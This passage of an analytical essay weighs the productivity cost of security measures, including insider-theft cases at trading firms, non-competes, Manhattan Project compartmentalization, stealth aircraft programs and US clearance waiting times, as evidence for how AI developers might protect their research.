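The largest recent case involves Richard Ho, whom the Chicago trading firm Headlands Technologies hired in 2019 for more than $1 million a year. *Quant Firm's $1 Billion Code Is Focus of Rare Criminal Case* (Dolmetsch, 2025) describes the firm's allegations that Ho secretly started his own company in the spring of 2021, while still employed there, and copied the building blocks of Headlands' price-predicting models "on a massive scale." He left that August, and his company was trading by the following spring. Headlands says it was soon losing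 tens of millions of dollars a month because his company could make the same trades first. It sued in 2023, and prosecutors charged him in January 2025.

Ho denies the charges and says he wrote the code himself. An FBI specialist told the court in September 2026 that the two companies' code resembled two textbooks with the same chapters and sections (Lee 2026, in the courtroom newsletter *Extra*). Headlands had chosen the files the specialist compared, and the defense questioned the specialist's knowledge of trading. The judge thought the case depended on whether the code was unique or in use at about 20 other firms. By early November, Ho was arguing before a jury that he had used no secret recipe, as Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial* reports.

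Limits on copying code don't stop an insider who tampers with a firm's models, because nothing leaves the firm. Jian Wu, a researcher at Two Sigma, secretly changed computer models that the firm used to trade, according to *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that the firm had already approved and released the models, and that he altered them between late 2021 and August 2023. Prosecutors say he earned $23.5 million while his changes cost clients $165 million (Stempel, 2025, *US charges Two Sigma quant researcher with $165m fraud*). To prevent such tampering, a second person would have to check each change to an approved model, which takes that person's time.

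In five of the cases, the dates show how long it took anyone to act.

| Person and firm | When the alleged conduct took place | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | June 2009 | Arrest in July 2009 |
| Gao, Two Sigma | By mid-2013 to early 2014 | Warning by mid-2013, arrest in February 2014 |
| Sazonov, Susquehanna | February 2017 | Dismissal the same month, arrest in April 2017 |
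| Ho, Headlands | Up to August 2021 | Lawsuit in 2023, charges in January 2025 |
| Wu, Two Sigma | Late 2021 to August 2023 | Charges in September 2025 |

These controls caught people more often than they stopped them. Goldman's monitoring detected the transfer only after the code had left the firm. Two Sigma noticed early what Gao was reading and confronted him, but according to the firm he went on emailing confidential research to himself. An arrest may deter other employees, but it can't undo a leak. All these cases reached prosecutors or a court, so they don't show how many thefts went unnoticed. It is harder to establish which firms use remote desktops or ban USB drives completely, and some may rely on monitoring and contracts more than their reputation for strictness suggests.

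### Contracts, paid leave and the courts

A non-compete clause forbids an employee to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. By the end of that time, some of what a trader knows should be out of date. Citadel's contract barred Mikhail Malyshev, who had run its high-frequency trading, and two colleagues from competing for nine months, according to *FBI Arrests Russian over Goldman Sachs trade secret theft*. In return, Citadel paid them $30,000 a month.

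Paid leave for departing staff is the easiest of these controls to price. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and each receives full salary for nine months afterward, the payroll rises by 7.5 percent. Those who stay lose no working time. The field loses nine months of work from each person who leaves, which would be a long time in AI research.

A firm can enforce such a clause only if it finds out that someone has broken it. Citadel learned of Malyshev's new company, Teza, only after Aleynikov's arrest revealed that Teza had hired Aleynikov, according to Finextra. Citadel sued, and a court later ordered Malyshev to pay $2.2 million for wiping evidence from his home computer. Many AI researchers work in California, where the law voids nearly all non-compete clauses. A developer there could offer to pay departing staff to stay at home, but generally couldn't require them to.

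Confidentiality agreements have a more basic weakness. Ernest Chan, a veteran trader quoted by Dolmetsch, said that people in the field often take only the concept, and that "You can't stop people from using the concept that is in their mind." Locked-down computers mostly protect exact code. An idea that employees can explain in conversation stays secret only if they choose not to share it or never learn it, and whether they learn it depends on how the firm divides knowledge among its staff.

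A jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010, and he had served about a year of an eight-year sentence when a federal appeals court overturned the verdict. According to the summary in Stanford Fair Use's *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the court accepted that source code was not a stolen "good" under one statute and that the trading system was not "produced for or placed in" commerce, as another required. Because Goldman never sold the system, the law protected it less well than an ordinary product. Fifteen months later, the same court upheld Agrawal's conviction for very similar conduct. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) attributes the different outcome to the fact that Agrawal had printed the code.

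Congress has since widened the federal statute to cover products and services that a company uses but does not sell. New York prosecutors tried Aleynikov again under state law, and he was convicted but spent no more time in jail.

Going to court also puts a firm's secrets at risk. In Ho's case, the judge closed the courtroom for parts of the proceedings, and at one hearing the public had to sit in the jury box so they couldn't see code on the screens. Firms often settle such disputes quietly or take them to private arbitration. The judge in Two Sigma's lawsuit against Gao asked whether the firm had gone "over the top" by having him jailed. Gao's lawyer argued that firms prefer prosecutors because they cost less than private lawyers and can apply far more pressure.

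### Jane Street's results under these controls

Trading firms are doing very well. Jane Street earned more than $40 billion from trading in the first seven months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, its previous record year (IBTimes UK, *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*, 2026). Hudson River Trading's revenue rose 74 percent over the first nine months, and Citadel Securities had matched its record 2025 by late November (Davies, *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*, 2026).

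Jane Street and Jump Trading employ few people and pay them highly. Jane Street's British business spent $1.48 billion on pay for 790 employees, or about $1.9 million each (McMurray, *Jane Street's UK pay*, 2026). Its worldwide average in 2025 was $2.7 million. Jump Trading's main London company paid its 336 staff an average of $1.07 million (McMurray, *Jump Trading joined the $1m per head club in London*, 2026).

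Part of the work at trading firms is now much like work at an AI company. In *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, McMurray describes firms training their own language models on large clusters of graphics processors, the chips that AI developers also use. Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI laboratories, and Jane Street has separate internships for machine-learning research and engineering. So people do train large models inside firms that are very careful with their code. This is the industry's best evidence for an AI developer considering stricter endpoints, but it is limited because outsiders can't see how quickly the firms do this work.

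### Why the profits don't give the cost

Trading revenue depends heavily on the market and on the size of a firm's bets. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month since 2016. An internal memo attributed the loss mostly to the same trades that had done very well in the second quarter, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿，十年来首次单月亏损！*. One losing position was a stake in the fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose comparison between AI laboratories and trading firms opened this discussion. The firm's researchers had not become much worse in July and its security rules presumably stayed the same, so the loss is little evidence of how those rules affect research.

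The swing is large enough to hide a substantial security cost from anyone reading the firm's accounts. The figures imply that the firm earned more than $55 billion in the first six months. If its rules had cost it a tenth of its potential earnings, it would have missed out on about $6 billion, well under half of what it lost in July alone.

Results also differed widely by type of firm. Davies calls 2026 "pretty miserable" for quantitative funds, while market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell at any time, profited from prices that jumped around without going far in one direction. Both kinds of firm guard their code closely, so the controls can't account for much of the difference.

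Lists of record bonuses show only the firms that survived and did well. A firm that lost its strategies to a rival, or drove away its best people with tiresome rules, may have shrunk or closed, so it won't appear. Programmers who can't stand a locked-down desktop also take jobs elsewhere, so those who remain are the ones who mind it least.

High pay makes it easier to select people who will accept the controls, since people will put up with a lot for $1.9 million a year. High profits also let a firm absorb waste. If the controls used up a tenth of everyone's working time, Jane Street's London office would spend about $150 million a year on lost hours, which the partners there, who shared $1.86 billion of profit, could easily afford. An equally rich AI developer could also pay for lost hours, but it couldn't always make up for the delays.

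Competition between the firms also hides some of the lost productivity. When every serious rival locks down its computers in much the same way, they all slow down and none falls behind. An AI company that was the only one to adopt such rules would be worse off, particularly if its rivals were in countries where nobody asked them to do the same.

People disagree about how long trading secrets keep their value. Ho's lawyer compared trading code to an open can of Coke, which "quickly goes stale," whereas the drink's recipe keeps its value. If he is right, a firm needs to protect each secret for only a few months, and fairly light controls with a paid break for departing employees may be enough.

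But he had a client to defend, and other evidence suggests that trading code can stay valuable for years. Headlands claims that after Ho's company began trading in 2022, code he had copied by August 2021 was still costing Headlands tens of millions of dollars a month. In 2026 the judge still thought that protecting the code justified partly closing the courtroom. Goldman bought a firm for about $500 million in 1999 and was still using parts of its trading system when Aleynikov worked there a decade later. Individual signals probably fade within months or a few years while the systems that find and trade on them last much longer. AI developers may also have some secrets that fade quickly and others that last, though a training method, unlike a trading signal, doesn't become less effective when more firms use it.

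The biggest difference is the opponent. In most of these cases, a rival firm or a start-up stood to gain, and it had offices, bank accounts and employees within reach of American courts. Citadel withdrew its job offer to Gao within a week or so of his arrest, and Teza suspended Aleynikov and later fired him. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't cut a thief off like this, and it could offer him somewhere to live. Even without a state behind him, a suspect who goes abroad is hard to reach. Wu was at large when prosecutors charged him. In 2006 Two Sigma sued another former employee, accusing them of taking its property to China, and the two sides settled in less than three months on private terms.

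In the nearest AI case, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026 a federal judge upheld that verdict but acquitted him of espionage, Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," and the evidence too weak to prove he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Trading firms' controls have a fair record against people like him. None of the cases above tested them against a state agency that could plan for a year, pay an insider well and break into the servers from outside at the same time.

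## Dividing knowledge inside the organization

Compartmentalization limits how many people know a secret, which protects ideas that employees could carry out in their heads even when computers are locked down. If the recipe for a stealth coating leaks anyway, investigators can start with a short list of people who knew it.

The rule can reduce output in two ways. First, people who don't know what their colleagues are doing can't combine ideas with them. In a group of 100 researchers, 4,950 pairs could talk to each other. Dividing the group into five compartments of 20 leaves only 950 of those pairs, about a fifth. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing useful to discuss, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would. Second, people who don't know the reason for their work are bad at noticing when it goes wrong, because they can't easily tell a wrong number from a right one without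 knowing what it measures.

Much of the evidence on both comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some parts of the project followed the rule strictly and others did not, and participants argued about it for years afterward.

### Groves's reasons

Civilian scientists had begun dividing up the research before the Army arrived. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in 1942, extended the practice to nearly everything. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's staff could give an employee a piece of information only if the job required it, and then only as much as necessary. Where possible, people worked in small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss each other's work.

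The Manhattan Project divided its factory blueprints so that one person could learn little from any of them, and told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. It gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what the plant did. Most members of Congress did not know about the project, so when it needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, officials briefed seven legislators, who got the funding through Congress.

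Groves called compartmentalization the heart of security, but he also thought it made people more productive by keeping them to their own tasks and reminding them that the project existed to make a particular product, not to satisfy their curiosity.

One well-known episode supports him, at least for production work. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who ran the project's day-to-day administration, recalled that young women with little education were getting more uranium out of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, than the physicists who had developed the process. Nichols and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the process, agreed to a production race, and Lawrence's scientists lost. The women kept the dials where they had been trained to, while the scientists stopped to investigate small fluctuations. Workers at this plant had been given the false explanation, and their ignorance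 doesn't seem to have reduced output. But somebody else had already worked out the right settings. Researchers are supposed to find better ones, so the race is weak evidence about how secrecy affects them.

### Szilard's eighteen months

The most dramatic estimate of how much the policy slowed the work came from Leo Szilard, a physicist who had pressed for the project from the beginning. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realizing they could make enough light uranium, the explosive kind, for atomic bombs. They could have had it eighteen months earlier, he said, but "the two two's were in a different compartment." If he was right, and the rest of the project had sped up by the same amount, the first test would have come in January 1944 instead of July 1945.

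Nobody can check this estimate, and Szilard was hardly neutral. John Manley, a physicist who helped run Los Alamos, remembered him as brilliant but too impatient to put in charge of anything, and as someone who often had a new complaint about how things were going (Nuclear Museum's *John Manley's Interview (1965)*). The delay Szilard described also seems to have occurred mostly in 1940 and 1941, before the Army took over, when small budgets and slow committees were holding back the research too. On another occasion, Szilard said that compartmentalization had not been very successful because important matters gradually leaked through. Those leaks would have limited the delay the policy could cause.

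Other scientists also thought compartmentalization hindered the work, though none of them measured by how much. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy, left after about a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back." Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, wanted more senior people freed from the restrictions. The physicist James Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said the restrictions had wasted talent and time.

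A better-documented case of related work being kept apart involves the Navy. President Roosevelt had ordered that the Army run the bomb program and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations. The Navy wanted nuclear submarines, so the physicist Philip Abelson was working for it on thermal diffusion, a way of separating uranium isotopes with heat. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Groves was not up to date on this work until J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, wrote to him about it in late April 1944. By then both of the Army's main separation methods were in serious trouble. Oppenheimer had learned of Abelson's work through a memo to the physicist Edward Teller, according to a Nuclear Museum profile of Abelson. Groves then approved a thermal diffusion plant, which was built in 69 days.

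Groves later wrote that if he had recognized the method's possibilities, he would have built a bigger plant much sooner, which would have appreciably increased uranium production in the summer of 1945. The loss seems real, though far less than eighteen months. The need-to-know rule was only one cause, since the president had shut out a whole branch of the armed forces and the two services were rivals.

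The physicist Richard Feynman gave a small example of how research can benefit when someone hears about other people's problems. Before Los Alamos opened, a colleague sent him to the Chicago laboratory to learn each group's problem well enough to start working on it. Three decades later, in *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled asking one man there why he didn't try a different method. The man solved the problem in half an hour, after his group had spent three months on it. Feynman said he had been lucky, and he was an unusually good visitor, but nobody could have known beforehand that he would be useful to that group.

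### One wall around Los Alamos

In 1942, teams at eight universities and institutes were studying the physics of the atomic bomb, and Manley spent the summer traveling among them to carry results to Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley. He, Oppenheimer and others decided that this was a poor way to run the project and that the work should move to one place. *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?* (Thorpe and Shapin, 2000) describes the resulting laboratory as a single cell in Groves's system. Information could come in from the other sites, but none could go out unless Groves allowed it. In return, the scientists inside could talk to each other fairly freely.

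Security around Los Alamos was strict. Two fences surrounded the technical area, one of them nine and a half feet high and topped with barbed wire. Censors read the mail, security staff listened to some long-distance calls, and until the fall of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Inside, Oppenheimer's policy of June 1943 gave written material to anyone it would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily (the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*). Conversation was unregulated, though he urged everyone to think before speaking. His policy was looser than Groves's rule, which gave people only the information they needed to do their jobs.

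Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, proposed a regular colloquium at which scientists from the whole laboratory would hear about each other's work. Groves complained after the first, at which Oppenheimer had reviewed the entire program. They compromised by admitting only staff with science degrees, which excluded most of the technicians. Groves also forbade discussion of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge and of production schedules, even though Los Alamos needed this information.

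Manley recalled that about 400 people came each week. A speaker talked for roughly an hour, and the meeting might last two. If people worked 60 hours a week, a two-hour meeting took about 3 percent of their time, or 800 hours a week for the whole audience. Groves thought this sort of curiosity distracted people, and the meetings did take time away from other work.

The colloquium's benefit to the laboratory is hard to judge. Thorpe and Shapin collected many tributes to it, and most are about morale. David Hawkins, a philosopher on Oppenheimer's staff, thought it did more to maintain a sense of common effort than to pass on information, and Groves later said much the same. Victor Weisskopf, a theoretical physicist, thought people had to know the whole project to be creative. But he also said of another council at the laboratory that the feeling of knowing what was going on mattered even if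 it was an illusion. None of these tributes includes an example of a technical idea that came out of the meetings.

Communication between Los Alamos and the other sites remained tightly restricted. In June 1943, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer signed an agreement that listed what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other and named the people who could do so. It barred the two sites from exchanging information on production reactors, weapons and schedules. Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that it was too restrictive, and Oppenheimer and Teller were soon unhappy with the channels it allowed.

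Some of the loss would have occurred without any security rule, because specialists in a large organization lose track of each other anyway. In November 1943, Los Alamos set up a committee to improve communication with the other sites, and by January the committee was dealing with poor communication between the laboratory's own divisions.

### The punched-card group

The colloquium's entry rule shut out most of the enlisted technicians, some of whom operated the laboratory's IBM punched-card machines. Feynman's story about these operators is probably the most famous evidence against compartmentalization.

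The machines calculated what would happen inside a plutonium bomb as explosives crushed its core. Each machine did one kind of operation, such as multiplying two numbers from a card and punching the result on another. Operators carried a deck of cards from machine to machine in a fixed order, then repeated the cycle with the new numbers.

According to Feynman, the Army had picked clever young men with engineering ability, sent them to Los Alamos and told them nothing. They punched numbers they didn't understand and finished three problems in nine months. When he took over the group, he said they had to know what they were doing. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave a lecture explaining the purpose of the work. The operators were thrilled to learn they were helping to fight the war. They improved the methods, worked at night without supervision and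 finished nine problems in the next three months.

*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021), a later history by a Los Alamos physicist, supports the outline of this story but differs on the size of the gain. It found that the group went from less than one simulation a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945.

| Account | Before the lecture | After the lecture | Increase |
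|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Archer | Less than 1 a month | 12 problems in 4 months | More than 3 times |

The two accounts agree on the later rate of three problems a month and differ only on how slow the work was before. They also agree that the group began running several problems at once. Other machines stood idle while one deck was in the multiplier, so the operators sent a second and third deck, in different colors, around the cycle. Archer credits this with a major part of the speedup. It increased the number of problems finished per month but did not shorten the time each one took. When the physicist Robert Christie asked for results on the final bomb design within about a month, Feynman at first told him it was impossible.

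It is unclear how much of the gain came from telling the operators the purpose of their work. Running several decks requires knowledge of the machines, and a good supervisor could have arranged it without mentioning the bomb. But Archer says the operators found their improvements after the lecture, so learning the secret may have led to the extra decks. If the extra decks alone would have doubled the output, the rest of the increase would be a factor of about 1.5 on Archer's lowest figure and 4.5 on Feynman's.

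Other things had also changed. IBM delivered faster multipliers, which the group began using in November 1944. In January 1945, Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel, who had set up the system but had become fascinated with making a machine print tables of arctangents while the real work slowed down. Frankel knew what the project was for, so his case supports Groves's worry about distraction. Neither the new machines nor the new boss had an immediate effect, since the group finished no simulations in March 1945. That makes the lecture, which Archer thinks was probably in April, look more important. But problems started in March would have counted toward April's total, the operators had all been beginners and were improving with practice, and everyone was rushing to be ready for the July test.

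The best evidence that understanding mattered is a trick the operators invented for Christie's problem. If a machine made a mistake on one card, the error spread to a few neighboring cards in the next cycle, then to a few more. Instead of going back and repeating the work, as they had before, the operators took about ten cards from around the mistake and ran them separately. The small deck cycled faster than the full deck of about 50, so it caught up, and the operators swapped the corrected cards into the main deck. Inventing this trick required knowing how the numbers depended on each other. When Feynman came back from his wife's funeral, he saw decks in several colors and objected. The operators told him to get out until they could explain, and they finished the problem on time.

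Many of the punched-card operators came from the Army unit with the highest average test score, and one operator, John Kemeny, later helped invent the programming language BASIC. Keeping such people ignorant wastes more talent than keeping dial-watchers ignorant. The technical staff at most AI companies are more like the punched-card operators.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization slowed people down, and according to another of Feynman's stories, it may also have nearly killed some of them at Oak Ridge, where the project separated uranium.

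Staff at the plant kept measuring the purity of their uranium wrongly, despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and see what they were doing. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep information about the bomb in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once they had purified it. They saw no reason not to, so he asked if it wouldn't explode.

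The Army had considered this danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never have that much in one place. But it did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going, and that slow neutrons are far more effective at this, so a small fraction of that amount is enough to start a reaction in water. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though there would be no atomic explosion.

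No one therefore had all the necessary facts. Los Alamos physicists understood neutrons but hadn't seen the plant, and the plant's staff knew where the containers were but had never heard of the problem. The need-to-know rule requires someone to judge what each person needs to know, and here the people judging didn't know enough physics to realize that the plant's staff needed to be told some of it.

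Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely be stored together, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge. Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two piles could act as one larger pile.

A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that people couldn't follow a list of rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he explained. The colonel looked out of a window for five minutes and gave permission. Feynman was right, because a worker who knows only the limit on boxes per room, and not how neutrons behave, has no reason to check the room next door.

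Afterward the engineers set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the plant. They added cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spaced the boxes apart. Feynman was sure that the plant would have blown up otherwise. I would discount his claim a little because he was a great storyteller and the hero of this story, but his account of the missing physics is specific and makes sense.

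Fixing the problem took only some calculations, a flight and one meeting. The lasting loss of secrecy was that more people at Oak Ridge knew some nuclear physics.

### What got through the wall

Los Alamos built a bomb in a little over two years with open discussion inside the laboratory and strict secrecy toward the outside. That speed makes the arrangement attractive, but at least three people there were passing information to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist on the British team, gave detailed information on the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave data that confirmed and added to it. Neither knew the other was spying. The third was David Greenglass, an Army sergeant.

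The project's investigators did not learn of the Los Alamos spies until after the war. The National Counterintelligence Center judged that the Russians got their most useful information there. That might count against open discussion, but Los Alamos also held the most valuable secrets. Fuchs worked on the calculations for the bomb and would have needed to know much of what he gave away, however strictly the laboratory divided information. Greenglass presumably could not attend the colloquium, because he was a sergeant without a science degree, but he stole information anyway.

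Stricter places did not keep Soviet intelligence out either. Its agents obtained technical information from the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, although investigators discovered those leaks during the war and the laboratories dismissed the people involved. Aftergood (2014) reports that officials opened more than 1,500 leak investigations across the whole project, many of which turned out to involve carelessness.

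Britain divided its codebreakers strictly at Bletchley Park during the war but loosened those divisions afterward. Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, relied on staff vetting to build an organization with far fewer compartments, according to siginthistorian (2022), a blog on the history of British signals intelligence. Access to its reports outside the agency could still be tightly limited. Inside, employees could not demand to read another office's reports, and the most sensitive material had extra protection, but the agency was realistic about sharing. GCHQ is a second case of strict limits on outside access combined with relative openness inside, though the account gives no figures for output before or after the change.

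The wall is therefore a reasonable way to get good work out of people who need each other's ideas, but it relies heavily on not hiring spies. RAND's ISL5 makes the opposite tradeoff by banning anyone from belonging to two top compartments. Read literally, that ban would have disqualified Oppenheimer, whose colleagues said he was valuable because he understood what every division was doing.

### Two stealth aircraft

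American secret aircraft programs since then have usually relied on a small, isolated group. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, came from Lockheed's Skunk Works, a division known for building secret aircraft quickly. Its founder, Kelly Johnson, had written rules requiring managers to restrict the number of people on a project "in an almost vicious manner" and to use only 10 to 25 percent of the usual number. The rules also required strict control of outsiders and close daily cooperation with the military customer. The Air Force ordered the F-117 in November 1978. It first flew in June 1981 and was ready for use in October 1983, five years before the government admitted it existed.

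Security rules at Lockheed's Skunk Works wasted time, but they didn't stop the people designing an aircraft from talking to the people building it, who worked close by. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, wrote in his memoir that nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint. If one of two machinists went to the toilet, the other had to lock up the drawing until he returned. When a flight test manager ordered coffee mugs with the nose of the test aircraft on them, security officers classified the mugs, and his crew had to keep them in a safe between coffee breaks.

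The Navy's program to build the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, also restricted access, and it failed. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing the plane under a fixed-price contract worth about $4.8 billion. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was in reasonable shape. By June, the companies had admitted that they would overrun the price by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown.

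*Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on US secrecy, warns that leaders make wrong decisions when need-to-know rules keep relevant information from them. The Navy's own inquiry into the A-12 put most of the blame on other causes. Chester Paul Beach, the Navy lawyer who led it, found that cost reports inside the program already pointed to a large overrun, and that managers had passed on the optimistic estimates. He called the reluctance to report bad news an "abiding cultural problem." The people he criticized had access to the program and its figures. Restricted access may have helped them by leaving fewer outsiders to question the estimates, but unclassified programs have hidden overruns too.

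The contractors had a different complaint about secrecy, closer to Szilard's. They argued in court that the government had learned a great deal about stealth from earlier secret programs and had not shared enough of it with them, and that this excused their delays. If so, one compartment had knowledge that another badly needed. Nobody could establish whether the claim was true, because the evidence was secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that, since a court could not examine the claim, neither side could collect from the other over the cancellation. The dispute ended in 2014, when the two companies (Boeing had by then bought McDonnell Douglas) agreed to provide about $400 million in goods and services.

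The F-117 and A-12 programs were both secret, so secrecy can't explain why only the F-117 succeeded. Before building the F-117, Lockheed flew two small test aircraft, and it borrowed engines and other parts from existing fighters. The A-12's builders had to design a heavier aircraft for carrier landings, split the work between two companies and promise a price in advance. The comparison suggests that a secret program can move fast if the people cleared to work on it can talk to each other. It is weaker evidence on whether separate secret programs waste effort, because the only people who could check usually aren't allowed to.

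### Shared code and separate teams at trading firms

Trading firms face the same choice without any government rule to settle it, and they have settled it in opposite ways.

Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician and former codebreaker Jim Simons, reportedly lets its researchers see all of its trading system's code. Simons said in public talks that the best way to do research on a large scale was to make sure everyone knew what everyone else was doing. The researchers met every week to present and criticize new ideas, and their pay depended on the profits of the whole firm. Renaissance's main fund, Medallion, reportedly earned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, perhaps the best long-term record in the industry.

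Renaissance guards its methods closely from outsiders. It says almost nothing in public, and its Medallion fund is closed to nearly everyone except current and former staff, so an employee who leaves for a competitor gives up a great deal. Even so, two researchers left for a rival, Millennium Management, and Renaissance sued them in 2003, accusing them of taking its methods. The two sides settled.

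The hedge fund Millennium gives money to hundreds of separate teams, each of which runs its own strategies and keeps a share of its profits. Teams generally don't see each other's code. A trader who leaves can take only what one team knew, and the firm can close a losing team without disturbing the rest. But several teams may spend months cleaning the same data or testing the same bad idea. The division also reduces the firm's risk, because teams that copied each other would tend to lose money at the same time.

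Millennium has also made billions of dollars, so profits don't show which arrangement is better. Renaissance may do well because it shares, or it may be able to share because it hired exceptional people early and pays them enough to stay. Pay probably matters as much as the access rules. If a researcher's bonus depends on her own strategy, she has good reason to hide it from colleagues, and opening up the code won't do much. A share of the firm's total profits would give her a reason to explain it.

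Renaissance is also small, with about 300 employees. That is close to the 400 people who came to the weekly meetings at Los Alamos, and at that size everyone who needs to hear an idea can fit in one room. The leading AI developers employ thousands, so they would have to either restrict access to a much smaller group or trust far more people than Oppenheimer or Simons did.

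## Vetting staff and keeping the work on site

Weapons laboratories and defense contractors rely mostly on the government's clearance system to decide whom to trust with secrets. The system keeps checking people after it approves them, but these checks take up little of their time. Most of the lost time comes at the start, when new staff wait months for clearance to do the job they were hired for.

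### From job offer to full access

Suppose a weapons laboratory offers a job to a physicist who has just finished her doctorate. She needs a Q clearance, which ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) describes as the Energy Department's rough equivalent of Top Secret. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, only US citizens aged 18 or over are eligible.

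An applicant's employer takes her fingerprints and usually reviews her background before sending in the application. She must also pass a drug test within 60 days of signing the application form (NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Security* lists these steps). Los Alamos dismisses new staff who test positive for marijuana, even if they used it before receiving the offer, according to the lab's job notice *Security Specialist 2*. This rule might surprise the many AI researchers who live in California, where the drug is legal.

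The clearance form, the SF-86, covers an applicant's past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Agencies return about 3 percent of cases because of missing fingerprints or similar errors, and each takes about 12.5 days to fix, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the government's account of its vetting reforms.

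Investigators then check records and interview people who know her. Most work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon's vetting agency, and others for the FBI. Separate officials, called adjudicators, then read the file and decide. About 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end in approval, according to the minutes of a federal advisory committee on contractor security, NISPPAC (2026). The process can still be useful, since people with something to hide may never apply.

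The physicist's clearance makes her eligible to see secrets, but she can't see any particular one until her manager shows that she needs access to a program and the agency that owns the program agrees. At the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting, contractors complained that the military's procedure for the most sensitive intelligence programs had not improved in over a year. An Air Force pilot project had cut the time by 60 to 80 percent, so much of the wait was evidently avoidable, as with JIDO's software approvals. A Pentagon official said the pilot recovered about $100 million a year in lost work. If the losses shrank in proportion to the wait, the delay had been costing those contractors between $125 million and $170 million a year.

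The checks continue for as long as an employee holds a clearance. Investigators used to repeat the investigation every five years or so. Now computers search official records continuously, and a person looks into anything worrying. Employees will barely notice unless a search raises an alert, but an unresolved alert can prevent them from moving to another program. Contractors have complained that they can't find out how long the government will take to resolve one.

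### How long the wait lasts

Defense contractor employees seeking their first Top Secret clearance wait an average of 243 days, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate, and 126 for officials to review the file and decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

Other official figures are lower, mainly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

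| Applicants | Period | Cases counted | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors' staff, Top Secret | April to June 2026 | All | 243 |
| Government-wide, high-risk national security jobs | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 |
| Energy Department contractors' staff, Top Secret | October 2023 to September 2024 | Fastest 90% | 144 to 174 |

The government's target for high-risk jobs is 75 days, about half the time that even its faster cases take. The ClearanceJobs figures for the Energy Department are the closest to what a weapons physicist would face, though they are two years old. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found in December 2025 that most of the clearance statistics it reviewed were unreliable, so all these figures are rough at best. They also leave out some of the time at the start of a case.

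A researcher who stays four years and waits 243 days for her clearance spends 17 percent of her stay with only partial access. If she gets half as much done during the wait as she would with full access, she loses about 8 percent of her output. With the Energy Department's clearance times, the wait would be 10 to 12 percent of a four-year stay. If she left after two years, the 243 days would be a third of her stay.

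The effect on the whole organization depends on how quickly it hires. If 8 percent of a laboratory's staff leave each year and it replaces them all, about 5 percent of its people are waiting at any time. In a company that doubles in size every year, about 37 percent would be waiting. A fast-growing AI developer would therefore lose much more to the same procedure than Los Alamos does.

New staff waiting for clearance can use any unclassified work to learn the background and get to know their colleagues, as ClearanceJobs' *Working on Unclassified Work While Waiting for Clearance to Be Adjudicated* (2026) advises. A weapons laboratory usually has plenty of this work because it runs open research and unclassified computers, but a contractor whose only project is secret may have none.

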